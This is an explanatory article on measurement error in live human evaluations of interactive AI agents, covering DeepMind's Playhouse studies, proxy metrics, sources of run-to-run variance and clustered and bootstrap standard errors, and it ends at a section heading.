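# Measurement error and expert human performance in live evaluations of interactive AI agents

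## How people test an interactive agent live

An interactive agent is a computer program that acts on a person's requests and responds to what the person does next. Some agents handle customer orders or write software, while others control a robot or a character in a simulated world. Researchers can test such an agent by having people give it tasks in real time and judge whether it succeeded. This method is called online evaluation, and the AI company DeepMind relied on it in a series of studies between 2020 and 2022. The term can also mean testing on live websites, as in the benchmark from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025), or comparing versions of a product on its users, as in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026).

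DeepMind's studies took place in the Playhouse, a simulated house whose rooms, furniture, toys and household objects change from one episode to the next. Two players move around in it as robots. One, the setter, types instructions or questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out. In one example from *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022), a person asked the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. The agent has to work out which object the person means, find it, grab it, carry it to the tub and let go in the right place. Six people later watched the recording and marked moments of progress (picking up the roll) and setbacks (dropping it on the floor), and the team trained on marks like these. For evaluation, the setter watched the agent try and then reported only success or failure. The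 success rate is the share of attempts that setters judge successful, and the best agent in that study reached 89%.

Setters often got a loose prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you something", and made up a request to fit it after looking around the house. Sometimes the prompt added a condition, such as referring to objects by colour, and sometimes setters could ask whatever they liked. The recordings of human pairs that the team collected for its 2021 agent contain 778,808 different instructions. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) explains that the people who then tested that agent were cooperative and did not look for its weak spots. The success rate therefore describes ordinary use by well-meaning people and probably overstates how well the agent would do with anyone else.

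Whether an episode counts as a success can depend on who judges it. In the Playroom, the forerunner of the Playhouse, episodes lasted at most two minutes, and people who had not taken part scored them afterwards from recordings. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) describes an episode between two humans in which the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked for "the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table, found a blue keyboard there and lifted it. The episode counted as a success because the keyboard fitted the description. A setter who had the aeroplane in mind might well have marked it as a failure.

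### What a live evaluation costs

A Playhouse episode lasts five minutes and contains about 3.5 instructions on average. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports about 2,200 episodes for each agent. That is about 183 hours of interaction, or more than four weeks of full-time work for one person. The episodes can't be sped up because the person and the agent interact in real time. An agent that is too slow to keep up can't be tested this way, which ruled out the largest agent in the study.

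The team later scored more than 500 agents with a quicker method, in which people rate how an agent continues a replayed scenario. Evaluating 500 agents live, at 2,200 episodes each, would have taken about 92,000 hours.

Setters gave their verdict "after each interaction", which could mean after each instruction (about 7,700 verdicts per agent) or after each five-minute episode (2,200 verdicts per agent). The first reading is more likely, because the team timed each interaction from the instruction to the moment when the setter considered the task complete.

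### Two cheap substitutes

No research group can spend 183 hours on every small change to an agent, so researchers also use measures that need no live participants. The cheapest is a by-product of training. The 2021 agent learned by imitation: at every moment it assigned a probability to each action it could take, and training raised the probability of whatever the recorded person had actually done. The average log probability over a recording with $T$ moments is

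$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action at moment $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the solver had seen and read up to then, and $\pi$ is the agent's probability for that action. Values closer to zero are better. The imitation part of the training loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed, added up over a batch of recordings.

Average log probability weights every moment equally, but in most moments people do nothing in particular. Suppose a recording has 100 moments, with 99 of idling and one in which the person grabs the tissue roll. Agent A gives each idle moment a probability of 0.99 and the grab a probability of 0.01. Agent B gives all of them 0.9. A averages −0.056 and B averages −0.105, so A scores better, though it would almost never pick up the roll. In practice, DeepMind's team found that some changes to the agent's design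 improved the log probabilities but made its behaviour worse. People always rated agents lower when the team stopped training at the lowest loss on held-out recordings than when it trained them for longer.

Scripted tasks are the other substitute. A program issues an instruction from a template, such as "Put the X near the Y", and then checks the state of the simulated house to see whether the agent did it. These tasks at least test behaviour, and they show which skills an agent lacks. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as success, including how high the agent must lift an object, whether that height also applies to a table, and whether "cyan" is acceptable when the expected answer is "blue". In the 2021 study, corrections to the scoring rule for counting questions changed the same agent's score by up to 30%. Even people did not get full marks on the scripted tasks of 2020,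 partly because their idea of a finished task differed from the program's definition.

Responses to some requests can't be scored by a written rule. In a summary for general readers, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) contrasted the question "Who won this game of Go?" with "What are you looking at?" A few lines of code can answer the first by counting stones. The answer to the second depends on where the speaker is standing, what is in view, and perhaps whether the speaker is joking. Log probabilities also fail on open-ended requests, because they compare the agent with one recorded way of meeting a request when there may be many good ones.

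The team compared each measure's ranking of its agents with the ranking from live evaluation, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Log probabilities reached 0.46 and scripted tasks 0.64. The 2020 study, by contrast, found that its measures generally agreed about which agents were better, except for log probabilities. Both findings can be right, because the agents of 2020 ranged from one that could not see to one that succeeded more than half the time, and almost any sensible test will separate those. According to the 2022 study, these substitutes for live evaluation lose their value mainly once agents are fairly competent, which is when a team most needs to tell them apart. An agent may also learn the test itself. Agents that the team trained directly on the scripted tasks did well on them but struggled with people.

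DeepMind still uses the Playhouse, but it has recently relied on automatic scoring wherever a program can do it. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) scored Playhouse tasks from the internal state of the simulation and kept human raters, five per video, for tasks in commercial games that no program could easily check. Live judgement has also spread to physical robots. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities set up their own scenes, invented a task, and watched two robot-control programs attempt it without knowing which was which. The rankings from these comparisons were closer to a reference ranking than those from a conventional set of 17 fixed tasks. However, the reference ranking came from the same invented tasks, which put the fixed set at a disadvantage and makes the result somewhat less impressive.

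### Random error, bias, reliability and validity

Suppose an agent would satisfy 80% of all the requests that a certain group of people might make in the Playhouse. A team can't observe this rate directly, so it uses an evaluation to estimate it. The team collects 100 attempts and counts 83 successes. Then it repeats the whole evaluation with the same agent, new episodes and new judgements, and counts 77. Each complete evaluation is a run. The measurement error is the run's success rate minus 80%, so it is plus three points in the first run and minus three in the second.

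Error that goes up in one run and down in the next is random error, and its expected size is the standard error. For $n$ independent attempts with a true success rate $p$,

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 4 percentage points for 100 attempts at 80%. Most runs of this size would land between 76% and 84%. With 2,200 attempts the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, which sounds excellent, and is almost certainly too good to be true for a live evaluation. The formula assumes that the attempts have nothing to do with each other. In reality one person gives several instructions in one episode in one house, and DeepMind's team found that scores varied between participants, and also between sessions with the same participant.

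Bias is error that pushes every run in the same direction. The team noticed that setters give somewhat easier requests to agents that seem less competent. If this raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 85%, running more episodes would only measure the 85% more precisely. Giving weaker agents easier requests also makes the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is.

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between agents. If the true success rates of a group of agents have a standard deviation of 8 points and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, the reliability is 64/(64 + 16), or 0.8. If the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same evaluation has a reliability of 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and noise accounts for most of the variance in scores. An evaluation's reliability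 therefore depends on which agents the team compares.

Validity is whether a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. A scoring program that wrongly rejects the answer "cyan" will reject it every time, so a repeatable score can still be invalid.

A newer kind of evaluation, in which a language model plays the user, can give consistent results that differ from those with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-service test called τ-Bench. With GPT-4o as both agent and customer, the agent succeeded on 67.8% of the retail tasks, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points over three runs. When Sonnet 4.5 played the customer instead, the same agent scored 75.9%. The researchers then had people in the United States play the customer on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer,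 it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. On tasks it had failed in all five trial runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. This second gap probably overstates the problem, because the researchers chose those tasks for their failures, some of which were presumably bad luck.

Better simulated users may close such gaps, but it is hard to tell when they have. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, 2026) deliberately built ten kinds of fault into simulated users and tested four existing methods for checking them. No existing method caught more than six, and some overall scores rose when the simulated user was told to approve broken work. The researchers' own checks caught all ten.

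### Two questions to ask of any score

A reader who learns that an agent scored 89% in a live evaluation first needs to know whether a repeat of the test would give the same score. In a small experiment in *InteractiveWorld* (2026), three people in turn worked with an AI assistant on the same 36 tasks, following its instructions. Any two of them got the same outcome on 30 or 31 tasks, an average of 85.2%, so two people got different results on about one task in seven. Some of these differences cancel out in the total, so the success rate can vary less than the individual results, but a team has to measure how much less.

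Readers also need to know how an agent's score compares with that of skilled people, because people fail at these tasks too. DeepMind reported that its agent's 89% success rate was 93% of the rate humans achieved in the solver's role. Human scores also depend on the test conditions. When the SIMA team gave experienced players the same time limits as its agent, some as short as three seconds, the players often ran out of time, partly because of inattention at the start, network delays, and the difficulty of working the controls quickly enough. The team therefore reported two human scores, one with the time limits and one without.

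## Deciding what to repeat and what to hold fixed

Repeating an evaluation shows only the variation that comes from what changed between the runs. If a team tests its agent again with the same twenty people, it learns nothing about how the score would change with a different twenty. A team therefore has to decide what to change and what to keep the same before it repeats an evaluation.

### Where the variation comes from

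Six things can change the score even when the agent's design stays the same.

| Source | What differs between runs | Repetition that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own randomness | The agent chooses its actions partly at random | Give it the same request in the same situation several times |
| The tasks | One run happens to contain harder requests than another | Use new tasks with the same agent and people |
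| The setter | Some people ask for more, or word their requests less clearly | Have different people work from the same prompts in the same rooms |
| The judge | One person accepts what another rejects | Show the same recording to several judges |
| The session or date | People tire or change their habits, and computers slow down | Have the same people test the same agent on another day |
| The training seed | Different random numbers during training produce a different agent | Train the agent again and evaluate each copy |

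A Playhouse agent chooses each action at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, so it may grab the tissue roll on one attempt and walk past it on the next. The simulated physics isn't perfectly repeatable either. But according to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, most of the variation between repeated attempts at the same recorded request comes from the agent's random choices.

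The choice of tasks can determine whether two agents look different. An appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares an agent that practised on replayed human requests with one that practised on requests generated by another trained agent. The two scored about the same with live setters and on ordinary recorded requests, but the one that practised on generated requests did significantly worse on requests from people who had tried to challenge the agent. More live runs with cooperative setters, however many, would probably not have revealed this difference.

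In the later Playhouse studies, the person who set the task also judged the result. Someone who sets difficult tasks and judges strictly lowers the score in two ways. Testing with new people can't separate these effects, but having other people judge recordings of the same episodes can.

An agent's performance can also change when its design stays the same. Many of DeepMind's agents ran at closer to half of real-time speed, and a busy server would presumably have slowed them further. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) scored coding assistants on an index from 0 to 100. The model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 on a local installation but scored 60.6 in one run through an outside provider. To keep an agent unchanged, a team has to freeze the model and the software and computers it runs on.

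### Each design measures a different variance

Suppose the success rate of a run, in percentage points, has a variance of 1 from the agent's own randomness, 1 from the session, 2 from the tasks, 4 from the people who set and judge them, and 4 from the training seed. (These numbers are invented.) If the sources are independent, their variances add up, and the answer a team gets depends on what it repeats:

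| Design | Sources that vary | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, same tasks, another day | Agent, session | 2 | 1.4 points |
| Same people, new tasks | Agent, session, tasks | 4 | 2.0 points |
| New people, same tasks | Agent, session, people | 6 | 2.4 points |
| New people, new tasks | Agent, session, tasks, people | 8 | 2.8 points |
| Retrained agent, new people, new tasks | All of them | 12 | 3.5 points |

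A team could accurately call any of the first four figures its run-to-run variance. The last figure describes a training method rather than a single agent, because each retrained copy is a new agent.

The right design depends on what the team wants to claim. If the score is meant to predict how the agent will do with people who have never used it, each run needs new people and new requests. A team that only wants to check whether a software update broke something can keep both the same, which makes small changes easier to spot. To claim that one training method is better than another, the team needs to train several copies of the agent with each method.

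Repeating the same tasks with the same people is hard. A setter who watched the agent put a tissue roll in the bathtub on Monday will remember it on Tuesday. Setters in the Playhouse also make up their own requests, so repeating the room and the prompt will still produce new requests unless the team tells setters what to type.

Using new people on the same tasks doesn't isolate the effect of the people either. In the small *InteractiveWorld* experiment, two people got different results on about one task in seven, but some of that difference was presumably due to randomness in the AI assistant. To separate the effect of the people from that randomness, each person would have to try each task several times, but they would remember their earlier attempts.

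An agent's score varies less between runs when the tasks stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to resolve a reported software problem and automatic tests check the result. One agent, built on a model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points between runs. The formula for independent attempts gives 2.1 points for 500 tasks at that success rate. The formula gives a larger figure because it assumes a fresh set of 500 tasks for each run, and some sets would be easier than others, whereas the experiment used the same 500 tasks every time. Anyone who used the 1.0 figure as the uncertainty in how well the agent fixes software in general would understate that uncertainty by about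 half.

### What error bars over training seeds contain

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* includes a study of larger models and datasets in which the error bars on human evaluations can combine two sources of variation. The team trained three copies of each agent from different seeds, had people test each copy, and reported the standard error across the three. The copies' scores can differ because training produced better and worse copies, and also because each copy had its own episodes, with different requests and different verdicts.

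Suppose the three copies scored 70%, 73% and 76%. They might differ by that much, or they might be equally good and the evaluation noisy, and the team can't tell which from these three scores alone. If people tested each copy twice, any difference between one copy's two scores would be evaluation noise, and the team could work out how much of the difference between copies came from training.

The team reported small error bars, which is some evidence that neither source is large. But there were only three copies, and the error bars wouldn't reflect anything that shifted all three scores together, such as an unusually lenient month among the setters.

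*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* has the opposite gap. The team trained two copies of each kind of agent and used the scripted tasks to choose one for further testing. People then tested the chosen copy of the best agent, which succeeded 59.0% of the time, plus or minus about 1.1 points. That margin leaves out variation between training runs. It probably also doesn't account for the same people appearing in many episodes, because it is about what the formula for independent attempts gives for 7,000 episodes, roughly the average number per agent.

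### How much agents vary without any people

Bjarnason and colleagues built six agents by combining three language models with two sets of tools, and ran each agent ten times at each of two randomness settings. Within each of these twelve configurations, the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A team could easily have reported a two-point improvement after testing the same unchanged agent twice.

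One of the two settings was a temperature of zero, at which a model should always pick the most likely next word, so every run should be identical. The runs still differed, because rounding errors and the way servers process several requests together can change which word ranks first. In one pair of runs, the model's output was the same for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

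Setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling randomness did not make the DeepSWE-preview agent's scores any steadier. The standard deviation was 1.0 point both before and after the change, while the average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 five times on 16 programming scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one rude. They chose a middling model because it would finish many scenarios but be inconsistent enough to reveal variation between runs. Its quality index averaged 67.28, with a standard deviation of 0.94, but the index is an average of six scores, which can hide variation in any one of them. Five of the scores come from a language model acting as judge, and the sixth is the share of the 32 combinations of scenario and user that passed automatic checks. Fifteen combinations passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and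 the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Based on how often each combination passed, the pass rate would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from run to run, but a 6-point change in one of the six scores moves the index by only one point.

In a third study, the agent sometimes failed to deliver any answer. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. They ran each task five times in each of 432 configurations, which varied the agent's instructions, its time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and other settings. In 42% of cases, only some of the five runs finished. The share was 18% for multiple-choice questions about astronomy and 72% for RNA folding.

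The 42% figure exaggerates how often two runs would disagree. An agent that finishes nine times out of ten has a 41% chance of at least one unfinished run in five, but a second run would usually agree with the first. The researchers concluded that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each.

Results on single tasks were about as unstable in the other two studies. Half of the combinations in AgentLens had mixed results over five runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues gave the DeepSWE-preview model a different set of tools, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% had mixed results. Yet the total on SWE-Bench-Verified moved by only a point or two, because most of the lucky and unlucky results cancel out over 500 tasks, though they cancel much less over 32.

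### What live evaluation adds

The coding and science tests had no human setters or judges, though in AgentLens the measured variation includes randomness from the simulated users and the language-model judge. A live evaluation also has the agent's randomness, and adds differences between setters, sessions and human judges. We don't know how much variation these differences add in the Playhouse, since DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a repeated live evaluation of an unchanged agent. The 2022 reinforcement-learning paper has none, even in its appendix, so readers can't tell how much its 89% would change if the team ran the test again.

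The closest thing in the 2020 paper is a pair of scores for one agent, which scored 59.0% with live setters and 57.0% when it responded to replayed recordings of setters. But the two scores came from different methods. The team suggested that live setters may have kept out of the agent's way, which a recording can't do. Some of the two-point difference may also be due to chance.

### Two biases that more runs don't remove

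The first bias arises when setters adapt to the agent, as they did in the Playhouse by giving weaker agents easier requests. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 75% of hard ones, and a weak agent succeeds on 80% and 40%. If both get equal numbers of easy and hard requests, they score 85% and 60%, a gap of 25 points. If setters see the weak agent struggle and make 70% of its requests easy, its score rises to 68% and the gap shrinks to 17 points. Adding more runs would not correct this bias.

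The second bias is drift in the setters' behaviour. People who work with agents for months may learn which wordings agents understand, or get bored and start asking for stranger things. DeepMind warns in its papers that setters' behaviour can shift over time, partly in response to the agents, but doesn't report how much this changed the scores or in which direction. If a team tests an old agent in March and a new one in June, drift can look like progress. Repeating the evaluation in June doesn't help, because the setters still have the same habits.

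The simplest remedy is blinding, which means not telling setters which agent they are working with, so that they don't expect more of an agent because they know it is new. When DeepMind's team recorded pairs of people for the 2020 study, it didn't tell participants who their partner was, and it seated the two groups apart so that partners couldn't see each other's screens. But blinding can't do much about adaptation, because a setter who sees an agent pick up the wrong object twice can adjust to it without knowing which agent it is.

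To keep setters from adapting their requests to the agent, each request has to be fixed before the setter sees how well the agent does. The setter could type it before the agent starts to move, or the team could give every agent the same requests. The robot evaluators in *RoboArena* similarly had both programs attempt the same task, so neither could get an easier one. Fixing requests makes the evaluation less interactive, because people can no longer react freely to what the agent does. One compromise is to fix only the first request in each episode and report its success rate separately from the rest.

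Random assignment keeps differences between setters from favoring one agent. If Monday's participants test one agent and Tuesday's test another, the more demanding people may all end up with the same agent. If a computer picks the agent at random for each episode, these differences become random error, which adding more setters reduces. For the 2020 recordings of human pairs, the team also paired people at random, had them swap roles every 30 minutes and reshuffled the pairs every hour.

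Interleaving means that each person works with several agents in one session, so tiredness, practice and slow servers affect all the agents about equally. A setter who has just worked with a very good agent may judge the next one more harshly, so the order should be random to spread this effect across the agents.

None of this helps when a team compares agents tested months apart. For that, it needs a control, an old agent that it keeps unchanged and includes in every run. If the control scores 75% in March and 78% in June, and a new agent scores 85% in June, the new agent's lead is 7 points. The other 3 points of apparent progress since March are drift or chance. The control needs enough attempts for this correction to help. With 100 attempts at these success rates, its standard error would be about 4 points, and correcting for 3 points of drift would probably add more error than it removed.

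A control also works best when it is about as competent as the new agent. Otherwise setters will give the two agents different requests, and may change their habits differently for each. As agents improve, a team will have to replace its control periodically, and should run the old and new controls side by side at least once.

Automated tests can reasonably reuse old results as long as the models that play the user and the judge stay the same. Podivilov and colleagues, for example, compare each nightly run of their coding agent with a stored earlier run. With people, old recordings can only be used to check the judges, who can watch them again and give new verdicts. To check whether the setters have changed, the team has to run the control with them again. Each repeat also gives the team another live evaluation of an unchanged agent, which is the measurement missing from DeepMind's papers.

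## Estimating the run-to-run variance

A team can estimate run-to-run variance from the verdicts within a single run, or it can repeat the run and measure the spread of the scores. Doing both is worthwhile because a large difference between the two estimates usually means that the single-run estimate leaves out a source of variance.

The example in this section is invented, but its size matches DeepMind's live evaluations. Fifty people test one agent in a simulated house. Each person gives it 154 instructions and judges each result, for a total of 7,700 verdicts. The agent succeeds 5,775 times, or 75%. The team wants to know how much that figure would change with fifty new people and new instructions.

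### Starting with independent instructions

If the 7,700 instructions had nothing to do with each other, the formula for independent attempts would apply:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{7700}} = 0.0049,$$

or about 0.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it would run from 74% to 76%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions next to every score. The right formula for the standard error depends on how the team collected the data. Miller found that the report on the Llama 3 language models used the formula for independent attempts throughout. The resulting error bars were too wide on tests that gave partial credit and probably too narrow on reading tests with several questions per passage, because one misreading of a passage tends to produce several wrong answers.

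### Correcting for participants

Participants in a live evaluation create the same problem as the passages. Some people ask for simple things and forgive a clumsy finish, while others ask for difficult things and don't. Two verdicts from the same person are therefore more alike than two verdicts from different people. The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, measures how much more alike they are:

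$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between participants' long-run success rates, the rates they would record over an endless series of instructions, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance of a single verdict within one participant. If $\rho$ is 0, the long-run success rate is the same whoever gives the instructions. If $\rho$ is 1, each participant's verdicts are all identical, so 154 verdicts from one person give no more information than one.

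With $m$ verdicts from each participant, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 154 instructions each and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 153 × 0.05, or 8.65. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 8.65, or 2.94, which raises it from 0.5 to about 1.5 points. The 7,700 verdicts give about the same precision as 890 independent ones.

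Even a $\rho$ of 0.05 means that participants differ quite a lot. At a 75% success rate, the variance of a single verdict is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Five percent of that is 0.0094, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points between participants.

| $\rho$ | Standard deviation between participants | Standard error of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.01 | 4.3 points | 0.8 points |
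| 0.05 | 9.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.20 | 19.4 points | 2.8 points |

DeepMind's team doesn't appear to have published a value of $\rho$, so 0.05 is a guess. In studies that assign whole groups of students or patients to a treatment, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*.

A team can estimate $\rho$ from its own data. In the example, the fifty participants' observed success rates have a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Even if everyone had the same long-run rate, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 3.4 points with 154 verdicts each. Subtracting the squares (10.3² − 3.4²) and taking the square root gives the 9.7 points, and so the $\rho$ of 0.05. When everyone gives the same number of instructions, the team can calculate the standard error directly by dividing the standard deviation of the observed rates by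 the square root of 50, which again gives 1.5 points.

In practice some people give 40 instructions and others 300. A clustered standard error handles this:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2},$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is 1 or 0 for verdict $i$ of participant $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall success rate and $n$ is the total number of verdicts. The inner sum adds up how far each participant's verdicts lie above or below the average. If participants don't differ, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. This is nearly the same as the formula that Miller uses for groups of related questions. When Miller applied it to real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on one reading test tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a set of mathematics questions that each appeared in ten languages, it grew by a factor of 1.88.

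*Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* also calculates $\rho$ from a known design effect, as (design effect − 1)/(m − 1). The mathematics test has a design effect of 1.88², or 3.5, so its $\rho$ is about 0.28. A model that solves a problem in one language is therefore more likely than average to solve it in another, but success is far from certain.

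More instructions from the same people would barely reduce the standard error. Even if the fifty participants went on giving instructions forever, it would fall only from 1.45 to 1.37 points. Having 100 people give 77 instructions each would produce the same number of verdicts and lower the standard error to 1.1 points.

### Bootstrapping by participant

The bootstrap gives a similar answer without estimating $\rho$. The team draws fifty names at random from its list of fifty participants, putting each name back before the next draw, and includes all 154 of a person's verdicts each time that person is drawn. Some people appear two or three times, and about eighteen don't appear at all. The team computes the success rate of this resampled run, then repeats the procedure 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the 2,000 success rates is the standard error, about 1.4 points in the example. The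 middle 95% of them form a confidence interval, roughly 72% to 78%.

Drawing whole participants is essential, because drawing 7,700 single verdicts instead would break up the groups and give 0.5 points again. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that language models recommend, similarly draws whole combinations of model and prompt, 2,000 times, to put intervals around its variance components.

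Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, since the clustered formula is quicker. The bootstrap becomes useful for quantities that have no convenient formula, such as the ratio of an agent's success rate to a human's. If the same people tested both the agent and the human, the team can recompute the ratio in each artificial run.

Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a handful of participants, because resampling can't draw anyone more extreme than the people who took part. It also can't detect anything that affected all fifty participants alike, such as a slow server that week. The team has to run the evaluation again to detect such effects.

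### Repeating the whole run

The team repeats its evaluation twice, each time with fifty new people, and the agent scores 71% and 76%. The standard deviation of $R$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_R$ and average $\bar{x}$ is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{R}(x_r-\bar{x})^2}{R-1}}.$$

The average of 71, 75 and 76 is 74, and the deviations are −3, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 14, half of that is 7, and the square root is 2.6 points.

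Three runs say very little about the true standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for it runs from

$$\sqrt{\frac{(R-1)s^2}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad\text{to}\quad \sqrt{\frac{(R-1)s^2}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the two values of $\chi^2$ are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. For three runs these are 7.38 and 0.051, so the interval is 1.4 to 17 points. Nobody would seriously expect a run of 7,700 verdicts to vary by 17 points, but these three scores alone can't rule it out. More runs with the same observed standard deviation of 2.6 points would narrow the interval as follows.

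| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 to 17 points |
| 5 | 1.6 to 7.6 points |
| 10 | 1.8 to 4.8 points |
| 20 | 2.0 to 3.9 points |

The upper end falls quickly at first, so going from three runs to five is worth more than going from ten to twenty.

The same uncertainty affects the average of the three runs. Its standard error is 2.6/√3, or 1.5 points, but the usual multiplier of 1.96 is appropriate only when the team knows the standard deviation well. For three runs, the correct multiplier is 4.30, from the t-distribution, so the 95% interval is 74% plus or minus 6.6 points instead of plus or minus 3.0.

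Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If all twelve coding configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a true standard deviation of 1.4 points, most samples of ten runs would have standard deviations between 0.8 and 2.0. Chance could therefore explain nearly all the differences between the standard deviations they observed, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. They also report that one model's standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 when they set the temperature to zero. That rise could be due to chance too, because with ten runs per setting, one standard deviation would have to be about twice the other before chance became an unlikely explanation.

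### When the runs vary more than expected

In the example, the clustered estimate was 1.5 points and the observed standard deviation across the three runs was 2.6. If differences between participants were the only complication, three runs would vary at least this much about 4% of the time. This is reason to suspect another source of variation, but not proof, and the interval for the standard deviation, from 1.4 to 17, just includes 1.5.

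The most likely explanation for the excess is something that differs between runs but is the same for everyone within a run. The servers may have been slower during the second run, or the team may have recruited a stricter group through a different agency. Subtracting the variances gives 7.0 − 2.1 = 4.9, so these shared influences would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Adding participants in the same week would not reduce this variation.

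Armed forces have a similar problem when they test equipment with real operators over a few days. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* recommends a statistical model in which each day has its own random deviation from the overall average, so that the results can apply to other days. An AI team can use the same model, treating each run like a day, but it needs more than three runs to estimate the size of the deviations.

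The comparison is valid only if the repeated runs vary the same things that the clustered estimate assumes will vary. The expected standard deviation of 1.5 points assumes new participants in each run. If the same fifty people took part in every run, differences between them would not contribute to the run-to-run variance. The expected standard deviation would then be about 0.5 points, and an observed 2.6 would be much stronger evidence of another source of variation.

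### Separating tasks from attempts

The setters in the live runs made up their own requests, so the agent usually attempted each one only once. To find out how much the choice of tasks matters, the team picks 100 requests from its recordings, restores the room as it was, and lets the agent attempt each request ten times. It succeeds in 750 of the 1,000 attempts.

Let $M$ be the number of tasks and $N$ the number of attempts at each. The agent has a true probability $p_i$ of succeeding at task $i$, and the team observes a success rate $\hat{p}_i$ over the $N$ attempts. For that one task, only luck separates the two, and the variance is

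$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_i \mid p_i) = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}.$$

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $p_i$ over the whole population of tasks from which the team drew its 100. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the same population, which is the average variance of a single attempt within a task. The observed success rate on a randomly chosen task then varies for two reasons, and the law of total variance adds them together:

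$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_i) = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The overall score $\bar{p}$ is the average of $M$ such rates. If the team drew the tasks independently, the variance of the average is the variance of one rate divided by $M$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N}{M}.$$

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this formula for AI agents, although their symbol for the second variance already includes the division by $N$. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. With one attempt per task, the formula reduces to the one for independent attempts, because $\tau^2 + \sigma^2 = \bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average success probability.

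To estimate the two parts, the team computes $\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)$ for each task, multiplies it by $N/(N-1)$ to correct for the small number of attempts, and averages over the tasks. Suppose this gives a $\sigma^2$ of 1,250 squared percentage points, and the 100 observed success rates have a variance of 750. Of this, 1,250/10, or 125, is due to luck, which leaves 625 for $\tau^2$, a standard deviation of 25 points between tasks. The variance of the score is 750/100, or 7.5, and its standard error is 2.7 points.

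### Two error bars for the same score

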